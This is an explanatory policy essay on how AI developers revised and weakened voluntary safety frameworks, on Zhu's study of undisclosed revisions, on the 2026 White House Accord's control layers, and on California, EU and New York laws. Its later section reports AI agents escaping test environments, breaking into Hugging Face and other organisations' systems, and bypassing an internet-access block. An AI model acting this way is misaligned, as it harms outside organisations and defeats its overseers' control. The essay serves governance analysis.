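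A government can also revise voluntary commitments easily. The White House changed the scope of its own within two months, which would have been difficult with a statute. Wang and colleagues add that companies can try different methods, focus on goals other than reducing their legal risk, and apply one approach across countries with different laws. The frameworks did differ. For example, Magic and xAI relied heavily on numerical test scores, while Microsoft preferred descriptions of what a model could do because understanding of these risks was still changing.

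The best-supported argument is that legislators can learn from what companies try first. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. Two years later, the EU's code and a new California law both required large developers to have one. Legislators in 2023 would have had no working examples to copy and might have written the wrong thresholds into law.

However, governments can learn only from what companies report. Wang and colleagues found so little published evidence on some commitments that they could not tell whether companies had neglected them or kept their work secret. Stelling and colleagues criticize companies for revising their frameworks without listing the changes and the reasons for them. Governments learn much more from a voluntary period if companies have to keep such records from the start.

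Companies may also commit to less in writing once a law enforces what they wrote. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to weaken them, for example by replacing "we will" with "we may".

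## Frameworks rewritten, an accord signed and laws in force, 2026

A developer that expects to break its safety framework can usually rewrite it first. The council in the fire-door example could do the same. If it promises 1,000 inspections a year but expects to carry out only 600, it can lower the promise to 600 in the spring and report 100% compliance in December instead of 60%, having inspected the same doors.

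Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping a promise would cost a company $10 million, breaking it would cost $15 million in fines and lost trust, and amending it beforehand would cost $4 million in criticism. The company will amend it. A fine ten times larger wouldn't change that, because the company was never going to break the promise. Only a higher cost of amending would help, and that cost depends on people noticing what changed. If there is an even chance that nobody notices, the expected cost falls to $2 million.

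Companies need some power to amend their frameworks. The thresholds that developers wrote in 2023 were partly guesses about models that did not exist yet, and a company that could never correct a bad guess would probably promise less. But the company chooses when to amend, and it usually learns before anyone else that a promise is about to become burdensome.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

The best-known rewrite is Anthropic's. Its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, began with a promise to stop if the company's safeguards fell behind its models. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, prints the later wording beside the earlier. (Louis Yiven Zhu is a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute.)

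| Version | What Anthropic promised if its safeguards fell behind |
| --- | --- |
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause the training of larger models, delay the release of new ones, or both |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Act promptly to reduce the risk, with interim measures that two senior executives could approve |
| 2.2, 2025 | Pause training if a new model matched one that needed stronger security, until that security was in place |
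| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay development and release as needed, but only while Anthropic has a significant lead |

Under version 3.0, the promise to delay applies when Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic would then wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, but it could go ahead if it stopped believing that it had a significant lead. Anthropic also dropped a promise to delete a model's weights in some circumstances and turned some of its promises into recommendations for the whole industry.

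Anthropic said it wanted unilateral commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment", and that it would keep describing the risks it thought all developers had to address together. The case for this is that if Anthropic paused alone, less careful companies might take the lead, so Anthropic alone would be worse off and the world might be no safer. Levi's taxpayers reason similarly when they refuse to pay because everyone else is evading.

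The argument against version 3.0 is that Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. A promise to stop is worth most to outsiders when stopping would hurt the company, and rivals are the main reason it would. Whether version 3.0 is a sensible correction or a retreat depends largely on whether one careful developer's pause would reduce the total risk, which nobody has measured. A pause would reduce the risk if the model were dangerous in itself, for instance because it might escape its developer's control, but it would do much less if an equally dangerous model were about to appear elsewhere.

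The new condition is a more informative reservation than "local conditions" because it names a fact that could change. But only Anthropic decides whether it has a significant lead and whether the evidence about its competitors is clear. Anthropic knows little about its rivals' unreleased models, and outsiders know even less.

Anthropic announced this change openly. Zhu found no such announcement for the 2024 change, which replaced the original promise to pause with a promise to reduce risk promptly. Anthropic's published account of the 2024 revision listed 11 items, none of which identified that change.

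### Four companies and their competitors

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Zhu's excerpts show what each company changed.

| Company | Revision | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | It may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar ones |
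| Google DeepMind | Version 3.0, September 2025 | It may consider how much risk its model adds to what competitors' models already pose |
| Anthropic | Version 3.0, February 2026 | It will delay only while it has a significant lead |
| Meta | Version 2, 2026 | Its rule for a high-risk model went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |

Meta's change is milder than it sounds because the company still promises not to release such a model unless safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level. Under the old version, staff were also supposed to work towards that level.

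The other three companies made their restraint depend on what competitors do. Each clause is defensible on its own, but if every developer may relax when another does, all of them can relax without any of them breaking its framework. The 50 councils that would inspect only if enough others did were in the same position and needed a reason to believe the others would.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter control of AI and organised a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training. It did not grade the companies itself. It collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from published documents and a company survey, then gave it to seven people:

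- David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal
- Sharon Li, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison
- Tegan Maharaj, who studies responsible AI development at HEC Montréal
- Sneha Revanur, president of the youth campaign group Encode
- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley
- Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative
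- Yi Zeng, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance

They graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, using 37 indicators. Anthropic came first overall and in five areas, and OpenAI came first in risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Three companies failed: xAI, DeepSeek of China, and Mistral, which came last even though it had signed the entire EU code of practice. No company scored above C- in existential safety, the institute's term for the area that covers catastrophic loss of control.

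These grades are expert opinions. Each grader chose how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute publishes only the averages, so readers can't tell whether the panel agreed or a few harsh graders lowered a score. Several of the graders are also prominent critics of the industry. Their finding about the pause promises is firmer than the grades, because anyone can check it against the companies' texts. That finding also explains how Anthropic can lead the ranking while the institute urges it to reverse its February change. The index compares companies with each other as well as with a fixed standard, so a company can do worse than before and still rank first.

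### Counting the rewrites

Zhu's study measures how much companies weaken when they revise a framework, and how much of the change they tell readers about. It worked as follows:

1. Zhu collected every public version of the frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one, along with whatever each developer had published to explain each revision. Seven of the twelve had revised theirs.
2. For twelve revisions, Zhu matched each commitment in the old version to its counterpart in the new one and looked for commitments that were new. This produced 710 entries.
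3. Zhu judged whether each change was material, meaning that it altered the commitment's scope, its trigger, who was responsible, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a result.
4. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction.

Companies materially changed 306 existing commitments, and 75% of those changes weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For eight of the revisions, the company published some account of the changes. Those accounts did not fully identify 64% of the material changes. Under a more lenient test that gave credit for mentioning the general class of commitment that changed, they missed 30%.

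| Revision | Existing commitments changed | Share weakened | Not fully identified | Not identified at all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 57 | 82% | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 60 | 93% | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 32 | 94% | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 23 | 74% | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 16 | 38% | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 24 | 46% | 67% | 42% |
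| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 13 | 69% | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 15 | 73% | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 66 | 65% | No account | No account |

The last two columns also cover new commitments, which the 75% leaves out. Companies added 173, a third of them in Meta's revision. If every addition counts as a strengthening, only 48% of all material changes weakened a framework. Counting them that way is probably too generous, because a new commitment to hold a meeting doesn't make up for a lost commitment to pause. Companies mostly loosened the existing commitments they altered, but the 75% isn't enough to conclude that the frameworks became weaker overall.

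Some of the coding is also debatable. When a change strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another, Zhu counted it as a weakening. Leaving out those 54 cases lowers the share to 70%. Anthropic used to require a full assessment when a model had four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of improvements had built up. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Zhu counted this as a weakening because Anthropic dropped the computing trigger, although an outsider can check whether a report came out on time much more easily than they can check a company's estimate of effective computing power.

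### What the companies' accounts left out

Companies failed to fully identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. This looks like decoupling, since a company that wants to seem responsible would advertise what it adds and keep quiet about what it loosens. But on the lenient test the figures are 33% and 30%, a gap that could easily be chance. So companies mentioned the general subject of a change about as often for weakenings as for strengthenings, but they were less likely to say which way the commitment had moved when they had weakened it.

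In 2025, Google DeepMind revised its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old threshold referred to progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new one refers only to "historical rates". The company said it had "sharpened" its definitions, so readers would know to check them but would not expect one to have dropped the 2x figure.

Companies made other changes without mentioning them. OpenAI had promised to continue enabling outside researchers and governments to examine its models. The next version of its framework left third-party testing to the company's discretion, and OpenAI's list of twelve changes did not mention this. In March 2025 Meta replaced the file containing its framework without changing the version number. The framework had applied to models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones available, but the new text covered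 only those that exceeded them.

These omissions may not be deliberate, and Zhu does not infer intent. People who write a list of changes usually know which ones they set out to make, but they may overlook others they made in the process. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 did not fully identify 58 of that version's 86 material changes, even though it ran to more than 14,000 words.

A redline, which is a marked-up copy showing every edit, worked much better. Anthropic is the only developer to publish redlines, and it has done so for five revisions, though not for version 3.0. Zhu checked the small revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that the redline showed all five material changes. The company's other notes alone would not have fully identified two of those changes. But a redline marks a corrected comma and a dropped promise in the same way, so the reader still has to work out which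 edits matter.

### How far to trust these figures

Zhu is the only author, and no other person coded the commitments independently. A Claude model assisted with the first coding and repeated it three times, and two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50. Zhu held the hypothesis, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. Anthropic makes the models, and its two revisions account for 42% of the changes behind the 64% figure. Nothing suggests that the models favoured the company, but using coders with no connection to it would remove the doubt.

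The codes from the two models that recoded the sample closely matched Zhu's on whether a change was material and on its direction. Agreement was much lower on whether the company had announced the change, at about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even a tentative conclusion. Most of the disagreements were over whether the company had announced a change or only pointed towards it.

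The lenient figure is the least robust. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu rechecked the disputed cases, while the strict figure fell only from 67% to 64%. The finding that most changes to existing commitments weakened them is more robust, since the share stays between 67% and 78% whichever company is left out. There is no comparable study of, say, banks' risk policies, so nobody knows whether 64% is unusually high.

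### When companies did stop

In the summer and autumn of 2026, two companies held back in practice even though they had weakened their written limits. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test of their hacking abilities and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems from test environments without authorisation.

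OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the pause lasted two weeks and covered the training that prepares the latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the company also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

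On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around a block on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), reports that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they worked with tools. Later that month Reuters carried a Wall Street Journal report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

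Shelving a finished model is expensive, and it is the best evidence here that a developer will sometimes act on its own test results. It is weaker evidence that written promises work. Anthropic paused part of its training about six months after withdrawing its general promise to pause, so that promise can't have been the reason. OpenAI and Anthropic also decided for themselves what to stop and when to resume.

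Other pressures were strong by then. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and a share prospectus in which Anthropic warned investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the break-in, and that executives had pressed for faster testing. If that report is right, OpenAI became cautious after the harm was done and publicly known.

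### The White House Accord

On 29 September Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the two-page text, in which each company commits to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
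2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that any problems are fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The 2023 White House commitments called for outside testing of companies' models but not for any audit of the companies' controls. Self-reporting has been a weakness of almost every programme from Responsible Care to the British inquiries, so the third layer is an improvement.

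In other ways the Accord requires less than the Seoul commitments of 2024, because none of its four layers obliges a company to stop anything. If an auditor found that a company's controls didn't work, the company would have to fix them but could keep training and selling the model in the meantime.

The Accord also neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a single testing method, Business Standard reports, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Each company will therefore choose, and presumably pay, its own auditor. Financial auditors are also chosen and paid by the companies they audit, but they apply shared accounting rules and answer to their own regulator. The nuclear companies' institute was a stronger check still, because it inspected every plant and could compare them.

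The fourth layer depends on how independent the directors are. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes that elect the board. Committee members could still review his decisions conscientiously, but they would owe their seats to him.

A company that breaks the Accord faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. On legislation, the signatories agreed only that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which is even vaguer than Canning's warning to the West Indian assemblies.

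A federal law also looked unlikely. Duball reports that Trump opposed one, that Congress was deadlocked, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical change had made an earlier set of legislative proposals obsolete. In Segerson and Miceli's model, a company facing such a low chance of a law would agree only to cheap measures. Audits and committees are cheap for companies of this size, but a duty to withhold a model would not be.

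But the companies had other reasons to sign. The break-ins had damaged trust in their products, and an outside audit could reassure customers. Zuckerberg told reporters that the Accord was a start and would not be the only thing they did.

### The dates agreed in December

The Accord originally had no deadlines, but officials from the administration's AI task force agreed some with representatives of the six companies at a meeting on 3 December. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the task force, whose job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. The officials following up on the Accord therefore also have a mandate to help its signatories stay ahead.

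CNA lists the dates from the White House statement. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes one passage of the statement at greater length.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls on how models behave |
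| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The Seoul deadline prompted a burst of publications, so most of the six will probably announce something by the end of December.

They don't have to do much by then, though. They must hire an auditor, but they have no deadline for finishing or publishing an audit. The board committees are due to meet a month after the auditors start, which is too soon for much of an assessment. For technical controls, which come closest to preventing another break-in, the companies only have to produce a timetable by December. They committed to having minimum standards but will only "aim" to hold the board review, so they would not strictly break a promise if a committee met in March.

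The order of the deadlines also means that an auditor hired in December may begin work before the company has written its minimum standards, and will then judge the company against them. The most useful information at the end of January would be what those standards contain and who the auditors are, but the White House did not say that the companies would have to publish either.

### Promises that have become duties

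Three governments have meanwhile turned some voluntary promises into law, most clearly the promise to have a safety framework.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Main duties | What the company still decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a framework, follow it, justify material changes and report serious incidents | Its thresholds, tests and safeguards, and when to change them |
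| EU AI Act and code of practice | Enforceable since August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks; under the code, send the regulator a framework and each update | How much risk is acceptable, subject to the regulator's review |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Much the same as in California |

SB 53 applies in full to developers that build the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Its strongest provision is a fine of up to $1 million for a company that breaks its own framework or makes materially false statements about following it.

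But the fine is for breaking commitments, and a company can amend them without penalty. A company that materially modifies its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can change the text first and explain afterwards. Nobody has to approve the change. Zhu points out that the law does not define a material modification, and that a company can explain why it revised a framework without listing what it changed.

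The duty has had no visible effect on disclosure so far. Companies failed to fully identify 60% of material changes in the three pre-2026 revisions that Zhu examined, and 67% in the five from 2026. Eight revisions are far too few to show that the law failed, and some of the later ones came only weeks after it took effect. When xAI revised its framework in June 2026, it changed 34 existing commitments, weakening 24 of them, and Zhu found no account of the changes. California required one only if the changes amount to a material modification.

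Companies may also choose which document the law applies to. Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework since December 2025, and its section on updates closely follows the wording of SB 53. If this is the framework Anthropic must legally follow, California can probably fine the company for breaking it but not for breaking a more ambitious promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026, Anthropic moved its security audit commitments from the policy to the compliance framework. That may have made them enforceable, but the new wording is much less detailed. By the time Zhu looked, Anthropic had withdrawn the first three versions of the compliance framework, so readers could see its list of changes but not check it.

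The European Commission has stronger powers. It can now demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that signed the code's safety chapter must review their frameworks at least every twelve months. They must send each update to the Commission's AI Office within five business days, with a record of how and why the framework changed. The AI Office can compare the old and new versions itself, while most readers have to rely on the company's account of the changes.

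Even so, the provider proposes how much risk is acceptable. In June 2026 xAI dropped a numerical requirement that its models' answers be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. It replaced this with a promise to apply "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with a margin of security, wording that resembles the code's own. The old requirement was crude and not very demanding, but an outsider could run the test to check whether a model met it.

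Microsoft made a smaller change in the same direction. It had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve, the interval in the EU's code. Microsoft described this in its list of changes as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". It had replaced a voluntary promise with a legal minimum half as demanding. The same minimum would be an advance for Mistral, which had published no framework by the end of 2025.

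New York's law resembles California's, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the law's starting date as 1 January 2027, the day after the Accord's deadline for the companies to hire their auditors.

Zhu proposes that lawmakers require companies to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens it. This would place little burden on companies and would make quiet amendments riskier. It would not stop a company from weakening a promise openly, as Anthropic did in February. Preventing that would require either making changes subject to someone else's consent or having the legislature set the limit. The Commission comes closest to having this kind of outside control, because it can require a provider to restrict, withdraw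 or recall a model in the EU regardless of what the provider's framework allows.
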